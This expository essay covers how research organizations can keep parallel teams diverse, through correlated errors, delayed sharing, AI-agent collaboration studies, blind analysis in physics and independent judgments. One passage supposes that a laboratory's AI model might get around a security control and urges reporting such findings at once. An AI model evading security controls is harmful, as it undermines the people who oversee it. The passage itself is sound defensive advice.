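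Parallel work is therefore most worthwhile when the first stage is cheap, the manager learns a lot from it, and the designs could turn out very differently. It is a poor investment if most of the money is spent before anyone can tell which design is better. It is also less worthwhile when the designs are likely to share the same problems. In the example, the second team would save only about $8 million if the two costs had a correlation of 0.5.

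Nelson's argument doesn't require secrecy. The manager has to read both teams' results to choose between them, and the teams could read each other's results too.

### Mistakes that separate teams share

Engineers once hoped to make software much safer by having several teams write the same program independently and having the computer take a majority vote, so that one team's mistake would do no harm. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand should both fail on only one in a million if their failures are unrelated.

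The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After all the programs had passed an acceptance test of 200 inputs, Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million more.

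The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two inputs. Some programmers made the same mistakes, and some made different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Programs from different universities also failed together. The experiment shows that people who never talk to each other can still make correlated errors, but not that voting is useless. It used students and a single problem, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere.

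A simple formula shows how much such errors matter. Let *c* be the chance of a shared flaw that defeats every team, and let *p* be each team's chance of success if there is no such flaw. With *N* teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is

(1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)

The table uses *p* = 0.3.

| Number of teams | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 21% |
| 2 | 51% | 46% | 36% |
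| 4 | 76% | 68% | 53% |
| 8 | 94% | 85% | 66% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 90% | 70% |

Four teams succeed 76% of the time if they share no flaw, but only 53% of the time if the chance of a shared flaw, *c*, is 0.3. At that value of *c*, adding teams cannot raise the success rate above 70%. An organization with four teams would gain more by reducing *c* to 0.1, perhaps by giving one team different data or tools, than by doubling the number of teams.

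The drop from 76% to 53% occurs partly because a shared flaw lowers each team's chance of success from 30% to 21%. If each team's overall chance stayed at 30%, at least one of four teams with *c* = 0.3 would succeed about 63% of the time. The teams' tendency to fail together therefore accounts for about 13 percentage points of the drop.

The formula also assumes that the organization has a verifier. Without one, teams that share a flaw may seem to confirm each other. Doboszewski and Elder recount how astronomers using the BICEP2 telescope announced evidence of gravitational waves from the early universe. Their model of the dust was wrong, and dust could account for the whole signal. Data from another instrument, the Planck satellite, exposed the error. Four separate teams using the same dust model would probably have made the same mistake.

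### Two refutations of one hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, the rival AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that their AI models had found. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which true-or-false variables must be set to satisfy many short rules, each involving three variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

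*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that a Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dates OpenAI's core discovery to the same day.

The second refutation therefore saved no time. It also added less confidence than a second black hole image would, because both companies used Lean, software that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the ordinary mathematical one, so somebody still has to compare the two. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the formal statement correctly expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound on the running time. Anthropic gave the comparison to AI models, and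 other instances of the models that wrote its Lean proof reviewed it, according to a passage quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, which is also a problem for parallel teams of AI agents. A second company's proof gives some protection because it is less likely to contain the same mistake.

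Before October 16, the duplication also gave some protection against failure, since either company might have failed. How much protection depends on how often one would succeed where the other failed. Both solved a problem that had been open for 27 years on the same day, which suggests that they had a lot in common, probably including similar training methods and the same published mathematics. If so, they would also tend to fail on the same problems. Similarly, on November 23 both companies released proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, though the release dates don't show when each company found its proof. The results differed in strength, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both showed that a certain calculation needs circuits of more than polynomial size, but Anthropic proved a larger minimum size, so the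 duplication led to a better result than OpenAI's proof alone would have given.

The search took little enough computation to duplicate. Anthropic's model found the 3-SAT algorithm with 14 million output tokens (words or pieces of words), not counting what it took to build the model. Understanding the result took more human work. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo described the first version OpenAI sent to its outside reviewers as completely unreadable, and that the reviewers' team prepared a clearer one before publication.

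Other researchers simplified OpenAI's proof once they could read it. Shiva Kintali posted a version on the day of the announcement, according to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026). Ryan O'Donnell posted another within two days, which *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recommends as the place to start. Both versions have simpler arguments but do not achieve the best running time. Keeping the two companies' work separate had produced two proofs, but these simplifications depended on publication.

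## Delayed sharing and intermittent communication

An organization can also let everyone eventually see everything, but only after a delay or in bursts between periods of separate work. This is meant to give each team time to develop its own approach before it hears that another team is ahead.

### A route through 25 cities

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested this with the traveling-salesperson problem, in which people look for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The problem is rugged in the same sense as the landscape models, because a person who makes only small improvements to a route soon gets stuck.

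Each map had 25 cities. People worked in anonymous groups of three for 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each, or at most about 14 minutes per map. In some groups, members could see each other's previous routes in every round. In others they could see them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and in the rest they never could. The analysis covers 514 group trials, including a second set with a save feature. Each person worked on five usable maps, which implies roughly 300 participants.

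| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried, on average | Average quality of all routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | About as good as intermittent |
| Intermittent | 48.3% | 27.5 | About as good as constant |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | Worse than both |

Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route significantly more often than groups with constant contact. They also found it slightly more often than groups with no contact, but that difference could be due to chance. Their clear advantage over groups with no contact was in the average quality of their solutions.

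Weaker members could copy better routes. The leaders had no better route to copy, but they also improved most when contact followed a break. The other two members had tried different routes during the break, and a route that was worse overall could still contain a correct stretch that the leader had missed.

Constant contact brought more people close to the answer than intermittent contact did, but they were less likely to improve from there. They had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right in 18.5% of rounds and improved from that point 2.9% of the time. With intermittent contact, people were that close in 10.6% of rounds and improved 8.9% of the time.

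### Saved solutions, notebooks and leaderboards

In the second set of trials, the computer showed each person their own best route so far and let them reload it with one click. People then tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes. Average quality rose, but the advantage of intermittent contact disappeared. Groups found the shortest route in 39.1% of trials with constant contact, 39.3% with intermittent contact and 38.1% with none. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that saving solutions has much the same effect as constant contact, because both keep people close to an answer they already know.

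If a laboratory shares results once a month but keeps a common notebook open all the time, its staff are still in constant contact. Even with private notebooks, starting every new run from the best saved settings could reduce exploration. Laboratories should keep those settings, but they could require some runs to start from different ones.

A leaderboard might do less damage if it shows only scores, because a team that learns it is behind still can't copy the leader's method. The city experiment didn't test this, since people saw routes and their lengths together.

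### Code released at once or at the end

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a larger experiment in which immediate sharing performed best. They recruited 733 programmers through TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, and gave them two weeks to write a fast and accurate program for analyzing genetic sequences. An automatic test scored every submission.

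They divided the programmers at random into three groups of similar skill. In one group, everyone could read all submitted code immediately. In another, the code stayed hidden until the end. In the third, the code was hidden for the first week and open in the second. Even in the group with hidden code, everyone could see the scores and rankings throughout, because TopCoder insisted on it.

| | Code hidden for two weeks | Hidden for one week, then open | Open from the start |
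|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted something | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Open code reduced both participation and effort. Survey respondents reported working an average of 10 hours with open code and 14.1 hours with hidden code. Open code also narrowed the search. Three experts had recorded which of ten basic techniques each submission used, and Boudreau and Lakhani counted each combination as one approach. The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the hidden-code group, but it produced the best program.

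It could do both because the programmers had a good verifier and could reuse each other's work. Nearly everyone who submitted in the open group read other people's code, 34 submissions each on average. They could tell from the scores which code was worth building on, so they dropped weak approaches early and worked on improving strong ones. Every approach they used ranked in the top half of those tried in the experiment, judged by the best score each approach reached. Narrowing the search does little harm if the approach that survives is a good one. On a problem where the best early program can't be developed into a good solution, the same behavior could have left the whole group stuck.

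The experiment ran only once under each rule, so luck may explain part of the differences. The prizes also differed, because half of the open group's prize money went to people whose code the winners said they had used. The open group may have tried fewer approaches partly because it made far fewer submissions. It produced a new approach about every five submissions, compared with every twelve in the group with hidden code. Salaried employees can't just decline to take part, so a laboratory might lose less effort by sharing.

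The group that opened its code after a week is the closest to delayed sharing. It kept nearly all the variety and closed 12 points of the 29-point gap between the other two groups' best scores. This is encouraging for a director who wants some variety and some improvement in scores, but Boudreau and Lakhani included this group mainly as a check on the other two.

### Later evidence from contests and AI agents

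Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the city experiment with people, but later studies have examined open sharing in other settings. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 19 week-long contests run by the software company MathWorks, in which entrants could read and copy each other's code. Half of all entries were almost identical to the current leader, and the variety of code fell as each contest went on. Even so, the best solution at the end scored, on average, 40 times better than the first.

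Among entries that took the lead, small changes to the previous leader outnumbered radically different programs by 16 to 1. But the radical ones improved the score about eleven times as much on average, so they accounted for roughly two-fifths of the total gain. Most radical attempts failed, so an organization that judged work only by its success rate would probably underfund radical work. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, a follow-up study of 1,964 entrants, credits the progress to people who switched between copying and inventing.

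From 2004, the MathWorks contests opened up in three stages, and in the first, entrants could see only their own entries. This is a real example of a release schedule, but the organizers didn't run the same contest with and without the schedule.

Experiments with AI agents now give the strongest evidence for continuous sharing. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents that shared results during their work with the same number of agents working separately. One task was to shrink a program that recognizes handwritten digits as much as possible without losing accuracy. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four separate agents reached 3,160 and the best earlier human solution was 2,461. When one agent found a promising design, the other three adopted it within ten minutes, and each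 then improved a different part.

The separate agents did better early on, before the benefits of sharing had made up for the effort of coordinating. Sharing also gave no advantage on a set of computer tasks where the agents had no reliable way to rank unfinished work. Besides sharing their work, agents on a team each had to start on an approach that no teammate had claimed, and could adopt another's only after seeing a clearly better result. The experiment therefore supports sharing combined with assigned differences, which is one of the two answers to whether diversity requires secrecy.

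In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) found more harm from sharing. They combined three different AI models and let them read each other's complete solutions to optimization problems. The solutions became more alike within one round, and sharing tended to make the mixed teams' results worse. Teams of copies of one model gained slightly from sharing in most setups. This may help explain why the two studies conflict, since Park and colleagues also used identical agents, which had less diversity to lose. But Ann and colleagues ran each main setup only five times per problem, and a single problem accounted for most of the measured benefit of mixing models.

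### How long to wait and what to hold back

The right interval between exchanges depends on how long an independent attempt takes. In the city experiment, people with intermittent contact saw the others' routes only every third round. The experiment tested no other intermittent schedule, and this one can't be converted into weeks. A laboratory could instead count attempts, and wait to share results until each team has had time to try something, see it fail and try again.

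Some software that searches for algorithms also shares results intermittently. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), several populations of programs develop separately and periodically exchange their best members. *Island-Based Evolutionary Computation with Diverse Surrogates and Adaptive Knowledge Transfer* (2025) describes a similar system that exchanges solutions every 90 generations and improves sharply after each exchange. *TIDE* (2026) instead triggers an exchange when progress stalls. A manager could similarly let a team see other teams' work only once it is stuck, although a curious team might falsely claim to be stuck.

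The manager also has to decide what to hold back. Scores seem fairly safe to release, since the programmers with hidden code still tried 27 approaches while watching a public ranking. But the experiment had no group without a ranking, so the ranking may have discouraged some approaches. Complete designs are the riskiest to share, because others can copy them at once. A short description of the method is a possible compromise. *Evo-B&B* (2026) does something similar with populations of search rules. It regularly passes on information about good designs, but copies the rules themselves only into a population that has stopped improving. Ann and colleagues suggest sharing scores, descriptions or causes of failure instead of full solutions, but do not test which works best.

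Failures are harder to classify. If a team reports that a certain setting crashes the test server, the others save time and lose nothing. But they may abandon a whole approach if the team calls it disappointing after one unlucky test, which is how the simulated researchers in the bandit model go wrong. A manager could release specific faults immediately and hold back general verdicts. A failed attempt can also contain an idea that later succeeds. In a shape-packing task run by Park and colleagues, one agent's new rule for placing pieces barely raised the score for half an hour. Another agent read a description of the rule, wrote its own faster version and beat the previous record.

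Safety findings should be exempt from any delay. If one team discovers that its model can get around a security control, the others may be running models with the same weakness, and waiting for a monthly release would leave them exposed. Faults in shared data or tools should also be reported immediately. The black hole teams could not discuss bad telescope data because they wanted their agreement to count as evidence, but a laboratory that only wants to keep several approaches alive does not have that reason to withhold the information. A safety officer outside the teams could read all interim results and send warnings that describe the danger without giving scores. In doubtful cases the officer should release the information, since losing some diversity is usually the smaller harm.

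### A schedule for three teams

Suppose a laboratory has three teams of five people, each with its own approach, and twelve weeks to choose between them. It could use this schedule:

1. On any day, teams report safety findings and faults in shared tools to everyone.
2. At the end of week 4, all teams see each other's results and methods, but each stays on its own approach.
3. At the end of week 8, they share everything again, and people may now change teams.
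4. At the end of week 12, the directors compare the three approaches and choose.

The delay makes the teams duplicate some work. Suppose all three will run into the same 30 practical problems, each of which takes three person-days to solve, and that each team meets each problem at a random time during the twelve weeks. If teams share solutions immediately, only the first team to meet a problem has to solve it, and the total is 90 person-days. With scheduled releases, any other team that meets the problem in the same interval has to solve it again. If there are *k* equal intervals, the average number of teams that solve each problem is

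(*k* + 1)(2*k* + 1) / (2*k*²)

With three intervals this is 1.56, so the schedule costs 50 extra person-days out of the 900 that the teams work in total.

Waiting also makes the first release more reliable. Suppose each team makes 25 test runs a week, and two of the approaches succeed 50% and 60% of the time, as in the opening example. The table shows the chance that the worse approach is ahead when the teams first compare results.

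| Teams share | Chance that the worse approach is ahead at first release | Extra person-days | Share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 20% | 12 | 1% |
| Every two weeks | 13% | 24 | 3% |
| Every four weeks | 7% | 50 | 6% |
| Every six weeks | 4% | 79 | 9% |
| Only at the end | Under 1% | 180 | 20% |

Four weeks looks reasonable on these assumptions, because waiting two weeks longer loses another 29 person-days and lowers the risk by only about three points. The laboratory could avoid most of the duplication by letting teams post solutions to practical problems on the same day and holding back only scores and designs.

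Besides duplicating work, delayed sharing can keep a team on a hopeless approach. Even if first-week results would have shown that the approach was hopeless, the team spends another seven weeks, or 175 person-days, on it because people can't change teams until the end of week 8. The director has to accept some of this waste because the same rule protects a good team that had a bad first week.

### From minutes to years

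The participants in the city experiment could abandon a route and draw another in under a minute. A research team may need months to change direction, so it is less likely to copy a rival on impulse, but it is also less able to return to an approach it has dropped. The participants were strangers with no careers at stake, and they learned the exact length of every route as soon as they finished it. Many researchers wait months for a result and then disagree about what it means. Bernstein and colleagues expect no benefit from breaks on simple problems, or on problems so irregular that part of a good solution is useless in another solution.

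The best evidence on research that lasts years comes from patents, and it mostly shows that delay does harm. American patent applications stayed secret until the patent office granted them, which took about three and a half years on average. Under a 1999 law, the office began publishing most new applications 18 months after filing. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American applications with European applications for the same inventions, which were already public after 18 months. Under the new law, later patents cited the American ones 14.7% more often, and the citations arrived sooner. Inventors also abandoned fewer applications, and very similar patents came to overlap less. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, another study of the same law, found less duplicated research.

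Earlier sharing seems to have made people's work more different when their inventions were very similar. But companies have a strong reason to avoid what a rival has already claimed, because they can't patent it. The staff of a single laboratory have no such reason unless their managers give them one, for example by assigning them different work. Hegde and colleagues also found that patents on related but more distant inventions became more alike, so the overall effect on diversity is unclear.

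Some evidence from physics supports the opposite worry. Li, Wu and Evans (2020), in *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse*, found that physicists explored a narrower range of ideas where their collaborations were denser and more centralized. Li, Wu and Evans did not try to separate cause from effect, and physicists who already hold the same ideas may be more likely to work together.

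## Blind analysis: hiding the answer until the method is fixed

A blind analysis hides a team's own answer until the team has settled on its method, whereas delayed sharing hides other teams' results for a while. The researchers can still study the data and correct faults, but they can't tell whether a correction brings the answer closer to the one they expect.

Without this precaution, people tend to look hard for errors when a result surprises them and to stop looking when it matches their expectations. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this stopping bias. Their classic example is four measurements of the speed of light from 1930 to 1940, which all came out about 17 kilometers per second below the true value. A later review speculated that investigators had kept searching for errors until they got close to the accepted figure, and then stopped.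 Even if every error they corrected was real, the errors they stopped looking for would have biased the result.

Choosing which data to keep can also bias a result. Klein and Roodman imagine 2,500 events that are all noise, and ten selection rules that should each keep 90% of the events they are applied to. If each rule keeps just 1% more than it should, about 90 extra events survive all ten, roughly three times the typical chance variation. That excess could look like a new particle. They add that even a 1% average bias isn't easy to produce by accident.

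### Four ways to hide an answer

The simplest technique is to add a secret number, or offset, to the answer. Suppose a laboratory is measuring its new model's error rate on a test, and a rival has published a figure of 12.0% for a similar model. A program draws a random offset, say +3.7 percentage points, and adds it to every result before the analysts see it.

| Stage of the analysis | True result | What the analysts see |
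|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| After removing duplicate questions | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| After correcting a scoring error | 9.7% | 13.4% |

The analysts can see that the first correction added 0.9 points and the second took off 0.6, so they can check whether each makes sense. They don't know that the first moved their result closer to the rival's figure and the second moved it further away. If they knew, they might stop after the first. Once they agree that the method is final, they subtract 3.7 from 13.4 and report 9.7%.

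A second team can analyze the same data with its own offset, say −5.2 points. If its true result is 9.6%, it sees 4.4%, so the teams learn nothing by comparing numbers. When both have finished, they switch to a common secret offset of +1.8 points and see 11.5% and 11.4%. They now know their results agree to within 0.1 points, but they still don't know the answer.

The offset has to be large compared with the differences people care about. In KTeV, an experiment on the decay of particles called kaons, physicists drew the offset from a bell curve at least 30 times as wide as the precision they were aiming for. Two earlier experiments had disagreed, so they had two published figures to drift towards. The program also multiplied the result by 1 or −1 at random, which hid whether a correction had raised or lowered it. The physicists had to remove the random sign early to study their errors properly,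 but they kept the offset until a week before announcing the result.

Researchers looking for something rare can instead close off the part of the data where it would appear. Physicists on the E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory were looking for a kaon decay that would break a conservation law. They marked out a "signal box" where such decays should show up and tuned their selection rules on events outside it. They opened the box only when the rules were final, and found it empty. Klein and Roodman advise making the box larger than necessary, because the team can shrink it later but not enlarge it.

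Scrambling labels works well for comparisons between groups. A data manager might randomly swap the labels "treated" and "untreated" before an analyst decides which records to exclude and which statistical test to use. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, which recommends blinding to psychologists, notes that it takes at least two people, one to blind the data and one to design the analysis.

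The last technique is to plant false signals. Physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada wanted their second measurement of neutrinos from the Sun to be independent of their first, which they had already published. The result depended on a count of neutrons, so they let an unknown number of extra neutrons into the data and removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%. Nobody could tell whether the current count was too high or too low. The final result agreed well with the first one.

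| Technique | Who holds the key | What the team settles before unblinding |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden offset | A random-number program, or people outside the team | All corrections and error estimates, and whether separate analyses agree |
| Closed signal region | The analysis software, with a wider group approving its opening | Selection rules, the expected amount of background, and what to do if obvious background turns up inside |
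| Scrambled labels | A data manager who doesn't design the analysis | Exclusions and statistical tests |
| Planted signals | A program or a few insiders | The standard of evidence for claiming a discovery |

### A clock that ran at the wrong speed

Muons are heavy relatives of electrons and behave like tiny magnets. In a magnetic field they wobble at a rate that depends on how magnetic they are. Theory predicts this rate very precisely, so a measurement that doesn't match could be a sign of unknown particles. An experiment at Brookhaven had found a mismatch, and physicists at Fermilab set out to check it with the Muon g-2 experiment, so they knew in advance which results would confirm or refute the earlier finding.

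The Muon g-2 collaboration timed the muons' wobble with a clock that would normally run at 40 MHz. In March 2018, two Fermilab scientists outside the collaboration set it to a different, secret frequency, according to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* Gizmodo identified them as Joe Lykken and Greg Bock and reported that the settings for the first run were in two sealed envelopes in Lykken's office. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) states that the clock ran somewhere between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz for the last three years of data. That range could shift the answer by up to 50 parts per million, about 400 times the final uncertainty.

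Five teams analyzed the wobble, using four ways of reconstructing the detector signals, and each team added its own secret offset in software. After their work was finished and reviewed, they switched to a common offset. Comparing the results exposed small problems in two of the seven analyses that would count towards the final average. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) report in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* that fixing these problems changed the two results by a few parts per billion. The collaboration then froze the analyses and learned the true clock speed. Its rules required unanimous agreement before unblinding, according to the conference abstract *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2*.

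The final measurement, published in 2025, has an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion and agrees with Brookhaven's. By then theorists had revised their prediction, and the muon turned out to be no more magnetic than theory predicts, as Cho (2025) reported in *Physicists' best hint of something new vanishes*. The secret clock protected the measurement from wishful thinking, but it didn't prevent errors in the older prediction or ordinary mistakes in the measurement itself. While preparing the final result, the collaboration found and corrected a small fault in one of the reconstructions behind its earlier results, which were also blinded.

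### The discovery that LIGO faked

LIGO, in the United States, and Virgo, in Italy, look for gravitational waves, ripples in space that very slightly change the distance between suspended mirrors. Nobody had detected one directly when a strong signal arrived on September 16, 2010. The scientists knew it might be fake. A year earlier they had authorized about five colleagues to plant signals by nudging the mirrors, and had promised not to look at the data channels that would reveal which signals were planted. Kanner and Weinstein, two LIGO scientists, tell the story in *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*.

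The collaborations did not know that the signal was fake, and they treated it as real. They pointed telescopes at its apparent source, calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. An independent committee checked the work. On March 14, 2011, the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. After the vote, the director of the LIGO Laboratory opened an envelope and told them the signal was fake.

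According to LIGO's own account, the injection team had created the fake signal using old software with two bugs, one of which made the signal appear to come from the wrong part of the sky. The analysts had measured it correctly.

The possibility of a fake signal worked against both kinds of bias. Kanner and Weinstein write that people who thought the detectors were too weak to find anything had to accept that they might be wrong, while those eager for a discovery had to be careful about claiming one. Hundreds of scientists spent about six months working on the fake signal, though some of the analysis tools they developed were useful later. When a real signal came in September 2015, the scientists reused the 2010 checklist. Kanner and Weinstein credit the drill for the calm of the first few days, but this is their impression as participants, not a measured effect.

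### A galaxy survey that failed its own tests

The Dark Energy Survey photographed about an eighth of the sky. Matter between us and distant galaxies bends their light and slightly distorts their shapes, so astronomers can use about 140 million of these shapes to measure how clumpy matter is. Earlier results had hinted at a conflict with the standard model of the universe, and the astronomers didn't want to steer towards or away from one. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) describes three layers of blinding:

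1. The astronomers rescaled the galaxy shapes by a secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1 until the catalog had passed its tests. For example, the distortions should have no connection with blurring in the camera.
2. They altered the statistics calculated from the catalog as if the galaxies belonged to a universe with different properties. They removed this layer after choosing all their models.
3. They ran the full analysis without displaying its answer. A score for how well the data fit the model had to exceed 0.01, where values near zero mean a poor fit.

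Several tests failed at the third stage, and one of the six groups of nearer galaxies behaved strangely. The astronomers reviewed most of their software and ran the blind analysis three times without finding the cause. They dropped that group, passed the tests and only then looked at the answer. Dropping the group made no meaningful difference to the answer. But if they had seen the answer first, outsiders could reasonably have asked whether they dropped the group because it was faulty or because they disliked what it implied.

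### How good the evidence is

These cases show that large collaborations can work blind, but not that their answers would otherwise have been wrong. Klein and Roodman looked for signs of bias in past measurements of four quantities in particle physics, such as the lifetime of the neutron. They compared about 80 measurements with the average published before each one and with the modern value. If the stated errors explained all the differences, chi-squared, a standard measure of disagreement, should have been about 80. It was 131 against the earlier averages and 250 against the modern values, so the measurements were closer to what physicists already believed than to the modern values.

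Klein and Roodman call this effect "not striking" and note that they selected the four quantities themselves. Measurements that shared a flawed technique could have produced the same pattern through correlated errors, which blinding wouldn't have prevented.

Stronger evidence comes from a different practice, in which the people collecting the data don't know which group they are looking at. A survey of ecology papers that Pos-Darwinista (2015) reposted cites a finding that observers rated insect and other damage to woody plants nearly 500% higher when they weren't blind. But expectations can easily influence damage ratings made by eye, and the figure is weak evidence about analysts working with a fixed set of data. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who want more sciences to adopt blind analysis, treat its effectiveness as a question for future research. A good test would give many teams the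 same data and let only half of them see their results as they worked.

### What can go wrong

Exploratory work is hard to do blind, because researchers may not know what they are looking for. The physicist Burton Richter told Klein and Roodman about a search for a rare particle decay. An earlier experiment had set an upper limit on its rate of about one in a million, and the group concentrated on reducing background noise. Then Richter heard that CERN had seen the decay at about one in ten thousand. He changed one setting and found a signal that "could have been seen on the first day." A closed signal box can hide an obvious discovery in the same way.

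One remedy is to explore a random sample freely and hold back the rest. LIGO tuned one of its searches on 10% of the data and then left that part out of the final result. Blinding also demands less foresight than preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see any data. This is because a blind analyst can still adapt the plan to oddities in the data. Neither remedy helps much in the early months of a project, when people are still deciding what to measure. A laboratory could leave that stage unblinded and blind only the final comparison between approaches.

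Blinding can also hide real faults. *Status of the S8 Tension* (2026) reports that another galaxy survey, the Kilo-Degree Survey, altered its catalogs to blind its analysis, and that its astronomers concluded this had "effectively hampered the diagnosis of subtle systematic effects." Klein and Roodman recommend hiding as little as possible. The muon physicists could inspect almost everything about their detectors because only the exact speed of a clock was hidden from them.

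Once people see the answer, they may want to change the method. A total ban on changes could force a team to publish a known error. *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026) discloses that the astronomers found a bug in their distance estimates only after unblinding, then corrected it and reran the analysis without changing anything else. *DESI 2024 III* (2024), from a survey that maps the positions of galaxies, lists two updates made after unblinding, both planned beforehand. The safest course is to also publish the answer from before the changes. A group at the University of California, Irvine, did this in the 1980s after testing the law of gravity with a weight whose exact mass only an outsider knew.

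### Does it keep approaches different?

Blinding keeps researchers' expectations from biasing their method, but it doesn't produce additional methods. Muon g-2 had several methods because its teams developed them separately, and the Event Horizon Telescope's variety also came from separate teams.

Blinding can, however, stop different methods from becoming alike. In the example above, a team that saw 9.4% and knew of the rival's 12.0% might have borrowed the rival's scoring rules or exclusions until the two figures agreed. The laboratory would then have lost an independent approach. Physicists at J-PARC, a Japanese accelerator, wanted to keep earlier results from biasing their measurements of muonium, an atom-like pairing of a muon and an electron. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes the encrypted random offset of up to 8 kHz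 that they added to their microwave frequency.

Such a team can still read about the rival's method, because only its own result is secret. Silberzahn and Uhlmann went further in sharing methods in a study they describe in *Many hands make tight work* (2015). They gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. The answers ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a strong effect. Before the teams saw one another's results, the organizers circulated their methods anonymously and asked everyone to rate them, so people had to judge each method without knowing whether it gave a popular answer.

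A laboratory with two rival teams could try something similar by adding a different secret offset to each team's test scores. Each team would see whether its own changes helped, but not whether it was ahead. A director who knew both offsets could still stop a hopeless approach early, which is harder under a fixed period of delayed sharing. The scheme would fail if the teams could run the test themselves or count individual successes, as they could in a trial of ten runs. The director would also have to avoid revealing in meetings which team was ahead.

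## Collecting independent judgments before discussion

Blind analysis hides a result from the people measuring it. When a laboratory meets to decide which approaches to fund, people also influence each other's opinions. Several procedures hide those opinions until everyone has written down a judgment.

Suppose five researchers each have a private estimate of a method's chance of success, and they speak in turn. The first states their estimate unchanged. Everyone else gives a figure halfway between their own estimate and the average of the figures they have heard. The first speaker's private estimate then makes up 49% of the average of the five stated figures, and the last speaker's only 10%. If all five had written down their estimates before anyone spoke, each would have made up 20% of the average.

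*A normative theory of luck* distinguishes two reasons why people follow others like this: they may believe that the others know more, or they may feel uncomfortable going against the crowd. Both reasons are stronger when the speaker is senior, because a director often knows more and affects people's careers. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that groups can follow their most dominant or dogmatic members instead of the most knowledgeable. Members also tend to discuss what everyone knows and leave out what only they know. A director who speaks last avoids some of this, but only if the staff can't guess the director's view.

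### Why the spread of estimates matters

Averaging separate estimates helps because some of their errors cancel out. An identity gives the exact amount:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − spread of their estimates

The spread here is the variance, the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Suppose three people estimate 4, 8 and 12, and the true value is 10. Their average is 8.

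| Estimate | Squared distance from the true value, 10 | Squared distance from the group's average, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Average | 14.67 | 10.67 |

The group's squared error is 14.67 − 10.67 = 4, which matches the squared distance between 8 and 10.

Spread helps only if it doesn't come from worse estimates. If the third person had said 30, the spread would have risen to 130.67, but the average individual error would have risen to 146.67, leaving the group's error at 16.

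Now suppose the original three talk and all settle on 7. The group's squared error rises from 4 to 9, while its members' average squared error falls from 14.67 to 9. Studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether discussion improves accuracy, depending on which of these errors they measure.

### Four procedures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method for consulting experts without a meeting. They first used it in 1951 to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output to a certain level, according to Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*. It usually works like this:

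1. A facilitator sends everyone the same question, and each person answers alone.
2. The facilitator sends back a summary of the answers, without names. It may include people's reasons as well as their figures.
3. Everyone reconsiders and answers again.
4. The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop changing much, then takes the average or median of the last round.

André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven designed the nominal group technique for people in the same room. At first they are a group in name only:

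1. Everyone silently writes down ideas.
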